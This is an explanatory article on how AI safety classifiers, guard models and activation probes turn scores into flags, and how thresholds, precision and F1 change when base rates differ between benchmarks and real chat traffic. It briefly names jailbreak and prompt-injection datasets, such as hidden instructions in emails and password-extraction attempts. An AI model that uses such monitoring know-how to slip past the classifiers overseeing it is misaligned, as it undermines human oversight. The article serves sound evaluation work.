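# Decision thresholds and base rates when safety classifiers move between datasets

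## How a safety classifier turns a score into a verdict

A safety classifier is a program that assigns a score to a piece of text, usually a message to an AI chatbot or the chatbot's reply, to estimate how likely the text is to be harmful. The developer picks a threshold, and the system flags every text that scores above it. A flag may block the message, cut the reply short or send the exchange to a reviewer. Developers usually pick and test thresholds on labelled datasets, where the share of harmful text, called the base rate, can be hundreds of times higher than in the traffic the classifier later screens.

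Suppose a team tunes a classifier's threshold on a benchmark of 2,000 messages, half of them harmful. The classifier catches 900 of the 1,000 harmful messages and wrongly flags 100 of the 1,000 harmless ones, so nine flags in ten are correct. The team then runs the same classifier, with the same threshold, over a log of 100,000 chat messages, of which one in a thousand is harmful. If its error rates on harmful and harmless messages stay the same, it catches 90 of the 100 harmful messages and wrongly flags 9,990 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct.

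Both datasets are realistic. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) assembled a benchmark of 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found self-harm content in only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled at OpenAI.

### Guard models and activation probes

A guard model is a classifier, often a fine-tuned language model, that labels a prompt or a response as harmful or not. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) separates prompt classification, where the guard receives only the user's message, from response classification, where it receives both the message and the reply. Most guards first label the text safe or unsafe, then name a category of harm, such as violence, only if it is unsafe. According to *HaloGuard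 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), most production deployments now use guards to check both inputs and outputs. The open models that researchers most often compare include Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and the Allen Institute's WildGuard.

Running a second language model over every exchange is expensive, and activation probes avoid most of that expense. While a chatbot's model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers at each of its layers, its activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

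score = σ(w·x + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here x is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b the constant. The language model computes the activations anyway, so only the probe adds computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best ones roughly matched a prompted language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and the work led to probes in the public version of Google's Gemini.

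### Reading a score from two tokens

A probe yields a number directly. A guard model that is itself a language model writes its verdict as text, and the score comes from the step just before the writing. Language models produce one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Before each token the model gives every entry in its vocabulary a raw value, the logit, and converts these values into probabilities. At the point where the verdict is due, only the tokens "safe" and "unsafe" matter. With s and u for their logits, the score is the probability of "unsafe" once all other tokens are out of the running:

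p = e^u / (e^s + e^u)

The score is 0.5 when the logits u and s are equal, 0.73 when u is larger by 1, and 0.98 when u is larger by 4. Liu and colleagues apply the same formula to guards that answer "harmful" or "unharmful" and to guards that answer "yes" or "no".

Current practice goes back to two systems. In 2022, Markov's team introduced OpenAI's moderation classifier, which gave a separate score for each category of harm. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a general language model to begin its answer with "safe" or "unsafe" and took the score from the probability of that first token. For classifiers with one score per category, Inan and colleagues used the highest as the overall score.

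Later designs compute the score differently. HaloGuard 2.0 gives a probability after every token of a reply, so that an application can stop a harmful answer midway. LLaDA-Guard, introduced in *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026), estimates how probable the text would be if it were unsafe and how probable if it were safe. Its score is the difference between the logarithms of these two probabilities. Some guards reason in writing before they answer. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) let such a model finish its reasoning, supplied the opening of the answer field, and read the logits of "Safe" and "Unsafe" at that position. Asking models to state their confidence in words worked much worse. On several datasets, a threshold that limited false alarms to 1% of harmless inputs caught no harmful ones.

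### Guards that return only a verdict

Some classifiers give no score to threshold. The prompted language models that Kramár and colleagues compared with their probes return only a decision. When Inan and colleagues tested rivals to Llama Guard, Microsoft's Azure service gave whole-number severity levels and GPT-4 gave no probability. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a more recent guard that takes a written policy and a text and outputs a conclusion and its reasoning. A user who has only the conclusion can trade missed harm against false alarms only by rewording the policy or the prompt, with no guarantee that the balance will shift the right way. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' reasoning, describes a sampled yes-or-no verdict as a "thresholded, one-bit degradation" of the token probabilities behind it.

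The interface, rather than the model, often prevents users from adjusting the threshold. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) argues that Qwen3Guard cannot support an adjustable threshold because it writes structured text such as "Safety: Safe", whose first token carries no verdict. The paper promotes a competing product, and its argument looks wrong, because the verdict word comes slightly later in the output and anyone with the model's weights can read the logits there. Lek and colleagues do report AUPRC for Qwen3Guard, a measure that summarises performance over all thresholds and so requires a score. Customers of a closed service that withholds token probabilities cannot obtain a score this way.

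### Where thresholds come from

The usual threshold is 0.5. A guard that outputs the more likely of its two verdict tokens applies this threshold even if no one chose it, because "unsafe" is the more likely token exactly when p is above 0.5. Lek and colleagues test all guards at 0.5 because, they say, developers often do not know the real ratio of harmful to harmless inputs.

Flagging everything above 0.5 keeps the total harm from errors as low as the scores allow if the scores are calibrated and a missed harm is as bad as a false alarm. Calibrated means that, for example, 70% of inputs with a score of 0.7 really are harmful. Actual guards fall well short of this. Liu and colleagues examined nine of them on twelve datasets and found that models such as Llama Guard and WildGuard made most of their predictions with 90 to 100% confidence, including many wrong ones. WildGuard had the best calibration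 on prompts, but its confidence and accuracy still differed by 14.4 percentage points on average.

Scores also depend on the mix of examples in training. In the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), doubling the proportion of safe examples made the model more permissive, and some borderline texts moved from unsafe to safe. Harmful text tends to be far more common in training sets than in traffic. For example, each probe in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) learned from 2,000 harmful and 2,000 benign prompts. LLaDA-Guard flags a text that scores above zero, a cut-off that Lek and colleagues derive by assuming that harmful and harmless inputs are equally common.

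Results from Chegini and colleagues show how much the choice of threshold matters. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to reason before classifying and averaged its results over nine safety test sets. At a threshold of 0.5, the model caught 76.9% of harmful inputs and flagged 15.3% of harmless ones. With the threshold raised until it flagged only 1% of harmless inputs, it caught 13.8% of harmful ones. The same kind of model without reasoning caught 40.0% at that stricter setting, because its scores were less bunched at the extremes, which made it easier to separate correct verdicts from incorrect ones.

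Many developers therefore set the threshold themselves. One way is to try several values on labelled data and keep the one with the best balance of errors. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) describes a guard for Bangla prompts with a threshold of 0.43, tuned on 348 examples, and an alternative of 0.35 for users who want to catch more unsafe prompts. *AlignTree* (2025) reports a threshold of 0.59 for one of the nine chat models it covers. HaloGuard 2.0 stops a reply if a single token's probability reaches 0.975 or if two tokens in a row reach 0.70. The guard in *PGuard* (2026) has separate thresholds for queries and responses, and for text with and without images. Thresholds can't be compared directly across guards, because 0.59 on one model's scale may correspond to 0.9 on another's.

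Another way to set the threshold is to start from a false-positive budget, the largest share of harmless inputs that the developer is willing to flag. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, give the rule as a quantile. For a 1% budget, the developer scores a set of harmless prompts and sets the threshold so that 99% of the scores lie at or below it. The method needs many harmless examples but no harmful ones. One of their calibration sets has 200 prompts, so the threshold for a 1% budget depends on the two or three highest scores. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) applies the same rule to three small detectors of prompt injection, the planting of hostile instructions in text that a model will process. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set thresholds for Anthropic's classifiers so that the system refused 0.1% of the conversations in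 WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

How much traffic a classifier should flag depends on what happens after a flag. In a later system by Cunningham and colleagues, a low-compute classifier sends the exchanges it flags to a more accurate one. The first classifier can flag about 10% of traffic because its flags don't cause refusals. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds on one probe. Their system passes texts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and has a language model decide the cases in between.

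### Counting the errors

Any threshold divides a labelled dataset into four groups. True positives (TP) are harmful inputs that the classifier flags, and false negatives (FN) are harmful inputs that it misses. False positives (FP) are harmless inputs that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are harmless inputs that it lets through. The standard measures are ratios of these counts. The last column of the table gives their values for the half-harmful benchmark in the opening case, where TP = 900, FN = 100, FP = 100 and TN = 900.

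| Measure | In words | Formula | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (prevalence) | share of all inputs that are harmful | (TP + FN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN) | 0.50 |
| True-positive rate (recall) | share of harmful inputs that the classifier flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.90 |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | share of harmless inputs that the classifier flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.10 |
| Precision | share of flagged inputs that are harmful | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.90 |
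| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.90 |

A threshold's operating point is the true-positive rate and false-positive rate it produces on a given dataset. Each rate is calculated from examples of only one class, whereas precision and F1 combine counts from both.

F1 is the measure that guard-model papers report most often. A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two ingredients, so a classifier with perfect precision and a recall of 0.10 gets an F1 of 0.18, where an ordinary average would give 0.55. True negatives do not enter the formula at all. Some developers use a more general version, F-beta, which *AlignTree* uses to select its thresholds:

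F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

Setting β to 1 gives F1, and a larger β puts more weight on recall.

### A classifier with three scores

Real scores take thousands of values, which makes the arithmetic hard to follow by hand. An invented classifier with only three scores, high, middle and low, behaves in the same way. It gives harmful and harmless inputs these scores in the following proportions:

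| Score | Harmful inputs | Harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 1% |
| Middle | 30% | 9% |
| Low | 10% | 90% |

Such a classifier has two useful thresholds. The strict one flags only high scores, which gives a true-positive rate of 0.60 and a false-positive rate of 0.01. The loose one also flags middle scores, which raises the true-positive rate to 0.90 and the false-positive rate to 0.10. The team in the opening case carried the loose threshold from its benchmark to the chat log.

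Qwen3Guard labels texts "unsafe", "controversial" or "safe". Its strict mode counts controversial texts as unsafe, so it flags more texts. "Strict" has the opposite meaning when it describes a threshold, because few inputs exceed a strict threshold.

The team had good reason to prefer the loose threshold on the benchmark, where half the messages are harmful. The loose threshold has an F1 of 0.90 there, compared with 0.75 for the strict one. The strict threshold raises only 10 false alarms, which gives it a precision of 0.98, but it catches only 600 of the 1,000 harmful messages.

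## How common harmful content is in user logs, benchmarks and attack sets

The loose threshold that worked on a benchmark where half the messages were harmful failed on a log where one in a thousand was. Base rates in published datasets differ by at least that much. Under broad definitions, harmful text makes up a few per cent of ordinary chat messages and social media posts. Single serious categories of harm often make up less than 0.1%. In the datasets researchers use to test classifiers, the base rate ranges from 0 to 100%.

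### Chat logs and social media posts

The most reliable figures come from human review of random samples. Markov and colleagues drew texts at random from OpenAI's production traffic, and annotators found that 3.4% broke the company's content policy. In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) sampled users' opening messages from a public demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot, and judged 7.1% of 10,166 messages toxic. To save labour, they used an existing toxicity classifier to label the lowest-scoring messages as non-toxic. A trial suggested that this missed one toxic message in 48.

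The larger logs rely entirely on classifiers to identify harmful content. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected a million conversations by offering free access to ChatGPT, then ran two classifiers over every message. For *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released a million conversations from a website where visitors try out and compare 25 chatbots, and ran OpenAI's moderation service over them.

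More recent figures come from social media. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) read 1,000 random posts from 2025 and judged 27 (2.7%) unsafe. With so few unsafe posts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.9% to 3.9%. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) estimated how often Reddit replies contain personal attacks. They also used Civil Comments, an archive of reader comments from news sites.

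| Source | Unit | What counts as harmful | Who or what judged it | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov and colleagues | text from OpenAI's traffic | sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm, harassment | annotators | 3.4% |
| Lin and colleagues | user's first message | toxic or offensive content, including attempts to trick the chatbot into producing it | four researchers, after a classifier cleared the lowest scores | 7.1% |
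| Zhao and colleagues | user message | OpenAI's categories | OpenAI's moderation service | 6.05% |
| Zhao and colleagues | user message | toxicity | Detoxify, an open-source classifier | 8.12% |
| Zheng and colleagues | conversation with at least one flagged message | OpenAI's categories | OpenAI's moderation service | 5.4% |
| Singh and colleagues | Bluesky post | Bluesky's categories, such as threats, pornography and rudeness | two researchers, a third breaking ties | 2.7% |
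| Wei and colleagues | news comment | toxicity | at least ten annotators, half of whom must agree | 5.9% |
| Wei and colleagues | visible Reddit reply | personal attacks | the researchers | 1.5% to 7.0%, depending on the forum |

These percentages are hard to compare because each depends on what a policy counts as harmful. Sexual content accounts for 88.5% of the user messages that OpenAI's service flagged in WildChat, and for 62% of the flagged conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. A policy that allows erotic fiction would count far less content as harmful. If every sexual flag in WildChat were removed, the flagged share would fall from 6.05% to about 0.7%, or slightly more, since some of those messages also break other rules.

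Narrow categories are even rarer. In OpenAI's random sample, 0.09% of texts involved self-harm and 0.03% were hateful content with threats or calls for violence. The opening case's rate of one in a thousand is therefore realistic for a guard that detects one serious kind of harm, but too low for one that enforces a general content policy.

The rate of harmful content also depends on whether one counts messages, conversations or users. A conversation counts as harmful if any message in it does, so conversations usually show higher rates than messages. Zheng's team found flags in 5.4% of conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. When Zhao's team ran OpenAI's service on a sample of the same log, it flagged 3.1% of user messages. The rate among users would differ again, because a few people can produce much of the harmful content. In WildChat, 211 users sent one popular jailbreak, a prompt meant to trick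 the chatbot into breaking its rules, 3,903 times.

The base rate also depends on who is using a product and why. On Zheng's website, the same classifier flagged a user message in 2.3% of conversations with GPT-3.5-Turbo and 22.8% of those with Vicuna-33B. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes these conversations as evaluation sessions, in which users test models with adversarial and explicit prompts early on. The rate can also be lower when users choose which conversations to share. OpenAI's service flagged 0.16% of user messages in ShareGPT, a set of conversations selected this way, against 6.05% in WildChat.

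The public chat logs in the table date from March 2023 to May 2024 and come from free demonstration sites, so they are weak evidence about a paid assistant in 2026 or a bank's customer service chatbot. I would use 1 to 10% as a starting guess for the rate of harmful content in general-purpose chat under a broad policy, and measure the rate for anything else.

### Test sets and attack sets

Researchers' test sets are far richer in harm. Fomin combined 17 datasets of prompts into one benchmark, and their composition covers the whole range:

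| Malicious share | Datasets | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | AdvBench, HarmBench, InjecAgent, LLMail, Mosscap, Yanismiraoui | 23,120 |
| 95.3% | BIPIA | 15,000 |
| 90.5% | WildJailbreak | 2,210 |
| 49.7% | Jayavibhav | 10,000 |
| 40.0% | Qualifire | 5,000 |
| 37.2% | Deepset | 546 |
| 30.3% | SafeGuard | 8,236 |
| 0% | Enron, OpenOrca, Dolly, 10k Prompts, SoftAge | 40,922 |

AdvBench and HarmBench consist of harmful requests, such as asking how to get firearms illegally. LLMail contains emails with hidden instructions for an AI assistant, and Mosscap contains attempts to extract a password from a chatbot. The harmless sets include office emails from the Enron corpus and everyday questions from Dolly. SafeGuard has the fewest attacks of the mixed sets, but its base rate is still more than four times that of ToxicChat.

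The overall figure of 47% malicious doesn't correspond to any real traffic. It results largely from Fomin capping most datasets at 10,000 prompts to keep the computation manageable. Mosscap alone has 224,000 attempts. If Fomin had used them all and left the other datasets as they were, the malicious share would have been about 82%.

Meta's data for Llama Guard were similarly balanced. Inan and colleagues took the first human messages from conversations that Anthropic had collected to study harmlessness, and generated new replies with a Llama model. Meta's red team, which probes models for failures, then labelled 13,997 prompts and as many replies, marking 48% of the prompts and 53% of the replies as unsafe. A random quarter of these data became the test set, so Llama Guard's training and in-house test data had about the same base rate.

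Bluesky provides a cleaner comparison, because one team applied one policy to four samples from the same platform. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, labelled 1,000 posts in each:

- 2.7% of random posts were unsafe. (The paper shares several authors with the audit by Singh and colleagues, so the matching figure is no independent confirmation.)
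- 83.7% of posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled as harmful were unsafe.
- 34.6% of unlabelled posts that closely resembled the labelled ones were unsafe.
- None of the posts from verified organisations, such as news media and government bodies, were unsafe.

### Why builders add harmful examples

Random sampling wastes most of the labelling effort when harm is rare. At a base rate of 0.1%, annotators who read 10,000 messages find about ten harmful ones. Ten examples are too few to train on, and they measure recall only crudely, because each miss lowers it by ten percentage points. Annotators would have to read about a million messages to find 1,000 harmful ones.

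Markov and colleagues at OpenAI ran an experiment with three rounds of about 2,000 texts each, where random sampling would turn up roughly two cases of threatening hate and five of self-harm. Percentages based on so few texts are rough, which may be why the paper gives a different figure for self-harm elsewhere, 0.04% of user prompts.

To find more harmful texts, the team used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose what people label next. They scored a large pool of traffic and drew some texts at random, some from those with high scores, and some from those with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. About 40% of the chosen texts broke the policy, compared with 3.4% under random sampling. The share of threatening hate rose from 0.03% to 0.67%, or from about two texts to 40. The team had GPT-3 write examples for categories where active learning still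 found too few.

Enrichment changes which harmful texts a dataset contains, as well as how many. Zheng and colleagues built a small test set around 110 toxic messages that OpenAI's moderation service had failed to flag. A newer version of the service scored an F1 of 0.36 on it, while GPT-4 scored 0.71. This comparison is biased against the service, because its past mistakes determined which messages were included. The bias is more extreme in Majumdar's set of lookalike posts, which contains only posts that Bluesky's system had left unlabelled, so the system's recall there is zero by design.

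Harmless examples can be unrepresentative too. None of the four models that Majumdar's team tested with the full policy flagged any post from the verified organisations, so a developer who used only those posts would have estimated a false-positive rate of zero. On random posts, the same models had a precision of 0.31 to 0.55, so they wrongly flagged some ordinary users' posts.

### What a single-class dataset can measure

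A dataset whose items are all harmful has no true negatives and no false positives. It can yield a true-positive rate and nothing else of use. Precision is 1 at every threshold that flags anything, so F1 depends on recall alone:

F1 = 2 × recall / (1 + recall)

On a set where every text is harmful, the example classifier from the previous section has an F1 of 0.75 with the strict threshold and 0.95 with the loose one. A program that flags every text gets a perfect F1 of 1. Lowering the threshold can never reduce F1 on such a set, so the set cannot help in choosing a threshold.

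A dataset of only harmless items can be used to measure only a classifier's false-positive rate. Recall is undefined, and precision is zero if the classifier flags anything. The dataset is still enough to choose a threshold that keeps the false-positive rate under a set limit, but it can't show how much harmful content the classifier would miss at that threshold.

Researchers can combine a true-positive rate from an all-harmful set such as AdvBench with a false-positive rate from an all-benign set such as Dolly to get an operating point. But the sets also differ in authors, length, format and subject, so a classifier can learn to tell the sources apart instead of recognising harm. Fomin trained a simple classifier on a language model's activations to identify which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. In a benchmark made of single-class sets, any feature that identifies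 the source also identifies the correct label. Most of the dataset-specific features that Fomin found in the attack classifier traced back to single-class sets.

### Why flags do not give the base rate

A company might estimate how much of its traffic is harmful by running a classifier over its logs and counting the flagged texts. This count includes harmless texts that the classifier flagged by mistake and omits harmful texts that it missed.

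Counting a classifier's flags can underestimate or overestimate how common harmful content is. Singh and colleagues judged 27 of the random Bluesky posts unsafe. The platform's system had labelled 6 of those and none of the other posts in the sample, so its labels would suggest a base rate of 0.6% instead of 2.7%. On ToxicChat, Lin and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation service had a precision of 84.3% and a recall of 11.7%, so it raised about one flag for every seven toxic messages. HateBERT, an older hate-speech model, had a precision of 6.3% and a recall of 77.3%, so it raised about twelve flags for every toxic message.

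Classifiers with similar flag rates may also flag different texts. In WildChat, Detoxify flagged 8.12% of user messages and OpenAI's service flagged 6.05%, but only 3.73% were flagged by both, and 10.46% by at least one. Zhao and colleagues checked examples that only one of the two had flagged and found that most were toxic, so the true rate is probably well above either classifier's own rate. *ShareChat* (2025), a study of conversations from five chatbot platforms, found that the choice of classifier can change whether users or chatbots appear more toxic. Detoxify gave higher toxicity rates for users' messages than for chatbots' replies on four of the five platforms, while OpenAI's service gave higher rates for the replies on four of the five.

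If the classifier's error rates are known, simple algebra can correct the count. Write π for the base rate, TPR for the true-positive rate and FPR for the false-positive rate. Harmful texts make up a share π of the traffic and draw flags at the rate TPR. Harmless texts make up the rest and draw flags at the rate FPR:

flag rate = TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

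Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 for disease screening.

The formula is exact, but at low base rates it is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. The strict example threshold has a TPR of 0.60 and an FPR of 0.01. If 0.1% of messages are harmful, the flag rate is 0.60 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999, or 1.06%. With the correct FPR, the formula returns 0.1%. If the team believes the FPR is 0.9%, it gets 0.27%, nearly three times the true rate. If it believes the FPR is 1.1%, it gets −0.07%, which is impossible. Almost all the flags are false alarms, so a small error in their expected number can exceed the number of harmful messages flagged. On a half-harmful benchmark, the same error of 0.1 percentage points in the FPR would change the estimate by only about 0.1 percentage points.

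An error in the true-positive rate (TPR) distorts the base-rate estimate less. A team that used a TPR of 0.50 instead of 0.60 would estimate a base rate of 0.12%.

To estimate the base rate in this example to within a fifth of its true value, the team would have to know the FPR to within about 0.012 percentage points. Measuring it that precisely would take roughly 2.7 million harmless messages from the same traffic, even if the team knew the TPR and the flag rate exactly.

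It is cheaper to have people label a random sample and skip the correction. Wei and colleagues calculated how many items this takes to come within a fifth of the true rate with 95% confidence:

| True base rate | Items to label |
|---|---|
| 10% | 865 |
| 5.9% | 1,532 |
| 1% | 9,508 |
| 0.1% | 95,941 |

Halving the permitted error quadruples these numbers.

A classifier can still reduce the labelling work if people make the final judgements. In stratified sampling, the classifier sorts the traffic into bins by score, and annotators label a random sample from each bin. The overall share of harmful content is then estimated by averaging the bins' shares, weighted by the amount of traffic in each. Annotators can concentrate on the bins where harmful and harmless texts are most mixed, since a few labels are enough where nearly everything is harmless. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient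 but doesn't bias the estimate. In simulations on Civil Comments, the best version reduced the number of labels needed by up to half. On Reddit, the reduction ranged from 15 to 42%. For the legal advice forum, where personal attacks were rarest, the number of comments to label fell from 7,591 to 5,027.

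## Why precision and F1 change with the base rate

A team can estimate how rare harmful messages are by labelling a random sample of its traffic. It can combine this base rate with the error rates from its benchmark to predict what fraction of its classifier's flags will be correct. Below, p is the base rate, T is the true-positive rate and F is the false-positive rate. Suppose that T and F are the same on the new data as on the benchmark, so that only p changes.

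By the flag-rate formula from the previous section, the classifier flags a share pT + (1 − p)F of all traffic. The harmful part of that is pT, so

precision = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, derive the same formula from Bayes' theorem.

At a base rate of 0.1%, a million messages include 1,000 harmful ones. The example classifier's loose threshold flags 900 of them along with 99,900 harmless messages, so its precision is 0.9%. The strict threshold flags 600 harmful and 9,990 harmless messages, for a precision of 5.7%. Moving from the strict threshold to the loose one catches 300 more harmful messages and adds 89,910 false alarms. On the benchmark of 2,000 messages, the same move also catches 300 more harmful messages but adds only 90 false alarms.

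When p is very small, precision is roughly p × T / F. Improving T helps little, because T can't exceed 1. If the strict threshold caught every harmful message instead of 60%, its precision at a base rate of 0.1% would rise from 5.7% to 9.1%. If it still caught 60% but flagged 0.1% of harmless messages instead of 1%, its precision would rise to 37.5%.

### The base-rate fallacy

People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge an alarm by the quality of the detector and ignore how rare the target is. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

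Axelsson studied software that searches computer logs for break-ins. In his example, a small site produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which affects ten records, so p is 0.00002. A detector that catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000 has a precision of 66%. Precision falls to 58% if T drops to 0.70, but to 2% if F rises to one in 1,000, even with perfect detection. Axelsson concluded that developers should compare the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions they expect, rather than with the number of harmless events.

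The traffic figures were assumptions, and Axelsson knew of no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate. Studies of operators in power stations and mills suggested that most stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings are false.

Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found the problem little changed two decades later. Erbacher considered a network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day, or about 120 million packets an hour. A detector that raises false alarms on 0.37% of those packets would produce about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If each analyst handled 12 alarms an hour, the network would need almost 37,000 analysts on every shift. Erbacher counts each packet's alarm as a separate case, so grouping packets into sessions or merging duplicate alarms would reduce the number considerably.

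Erbacher also found that researchers use "false alarm rate" for several quantities. Some divide the number of false alarms by the number of harmless events, and others divide it by the total number of alarms. For the loose threshold at a base rate of 0.1%, the first definition gives 10% and the second gives 99%.

*SITO* (2026), an audit of a commercial service that screens messages for fraud and abuse, warns that a classifier with a small false-positive rate on a balanced test can still be wrong about most of the messages it flags in use. The vendor's documentation gives no false-positive rate for harmless text, so customers cannot predict the service's precision.

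### Scanning private messages for rare abuse

The base-rate argument also appears in the European dispute over scanning private messages for child sexual abuse. CNA's *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers* reported in July 2026 that platforms may scan chats until 2028 while lawmakers work on longer-term rules. The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (2026) reported that by 1 December, 594 researchers had signed a letter against general scanning. They warned that an error rate of a few percentage points would expose the private information of millions of people. *SoK* (2023), a review of moderation for encrypted messages, estimated that machine-learning classifiers could produce hundreds of millions of false positives a day at WhatsApp's scale.

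Wilde (2026) points out in *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* that the base rate depends on whom the authorities scan. Prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia found false-positive rates of 5 to 7% when they tested research classifiers on seized material. Suppose such a classifier catches every abuse image and wrongly flags 5% of the others. On a suspect's drive where 20% of the images show abuse, 83% of the flags are correct. In ordinary chats where one image in 100,000 shows abuse, about one flag in 5,000 is correct.

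Wilde also reports that these prosecutors declined to open around 2,300 investigations in 2024 because the people referred to them had done nothing wrong. This is weaker evidence for the base-rate argument than it looks, because the software had correctly identified real abuse material. Criminals had hijacked these people's accounts and posted it.

*Claims by academic group calling for EU to abandon CSAM-blocking policies*, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's answer to an earlier open letter, gives two good replies to critics of scanning. The charity objects that critics never say how many false positives would be acceptable, and that the many errors people predicted from PhotoDNA, which compares images with a database of known abuse images, never occurred. PhotoDNA's record is good evidence about matching known images, where F can be extremely small, but weak evidence about classifiers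 that judge new images or text, where F may be several per cent.

The other reply is that people check the flags. Levy and Robinson, two technical directors in British intelligence, stress in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022) that several independent checks precede any referral to the police. These checks protect innocent users from investigation, but moderators still have to look at the private messages behind every false alarm. A stricter threshold would reduce their workload but miss more abuse. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021) argues that, without human screening, a threshold strict enough to keep the number of flags manageable would miss most of the serious cases.

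### F1 and the crossover at 14.5%

F1 depends on the base rate because precision does. In the formula F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), the true positives make up a share pT of the data, the false positives (1 − p)F and the false negatives p(1 − T). Substituting these shares gives

F1 = 2pT / (p(1 + T) + (1 − p)F)

*Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) has an equivalent formula in medical vocabulary, where T is the sensitivity of a test and 1 − F its specificity. For the example classifier, the results are:

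| Base rate | Precision, loose | Precision, strict | F1, loose | F1, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 14.5% | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 7% | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| 0.1% | 0.009 | 0.057 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The strict threshold has higher precision at every base rate below 100%. The loose threshold has higher F1 on balanced data, but at some point as the base rate falls from 50% to 7%, the strict threshold's F1 becomes higher, even though neither threshold's error rates change.

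To find the crossover, write o for the odds of harm, p / (1 − p), and turn the F1 formula upside down:

1 / F1 = 1/2 + (F + o) / (2oT)

At any given base rate, then, the threshold with the larger value of T / (F + o) has the higher F1. On balanced data o is 1, which is so much larger than either false-positive rate that T largely settles the comparison. At a base rate of 0.1%, o is only 0.001, and the comparison comes down almost entirely to T / F, which is 9 for the loose threshold and 60 for the strict one. The two thresholds tie when

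0.90 / (0.10 + o) = 0.60 / (0.01 + o)

This gives o = 0.17, and therefore p = 0.17 / 1.17, or about 14.5%.

*Never mind the metrics* (2022) shows this geometrically. On a graph with F on the horizontal axis and T on the vertical axis, points with the same F1 lie on a straight line. These lines all meet on the horizontal axis, a distance o to the left of zero, and steeper lines mean higher F1. As harm becomes rarer, the meeting point moves towards zero, and the line from it to the strict threshold becomes steeper than the line to the loose one.

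Which of two classifiers has the higher F1 can also depend on the base rate. Brabec and colleagues recalculated the F1 of two classifiers on one dataset for a range of base rates, and the plotted curves crossed. They warn that researchers could choose a base rate at which their own classifier has the higher F1. If one classifier has both the higher T and the lower F, it has the higher F1 at every base rate, so the choice of base rate can't change the ranking.

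The crossover is between only two fixed settings. When the threshold can be set anywhere in the range of scores, the value that maximises F1 also changes with the base rate. The next section derives this relationship.

### The score for flagging everything

A program that flags every message has T = 1 and F = 1. Its precision equals the base rate, and its F1 is

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

*What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015) gives the base rate, p, as both the classifier's precision and its F1. This is correct for precision, but F1 is almost 2p when the base rate is low.

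Flagging every message gives an F1 of 0.002 at a base rate of 0.1%, 0.13 at 7%, 0.67 at 50% and 1 on an all-harmful set. A classifier that catches half of all harmful messages and never raises a false alarm also has an F1 of 0.67 on balanced data. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without the flag-everything baseline. The strict threshold's F1 of 0.75 on balanced data is only 0.08 above that baseline, whereas its 0.69 at a base rate of 7% is 0.56 above it.

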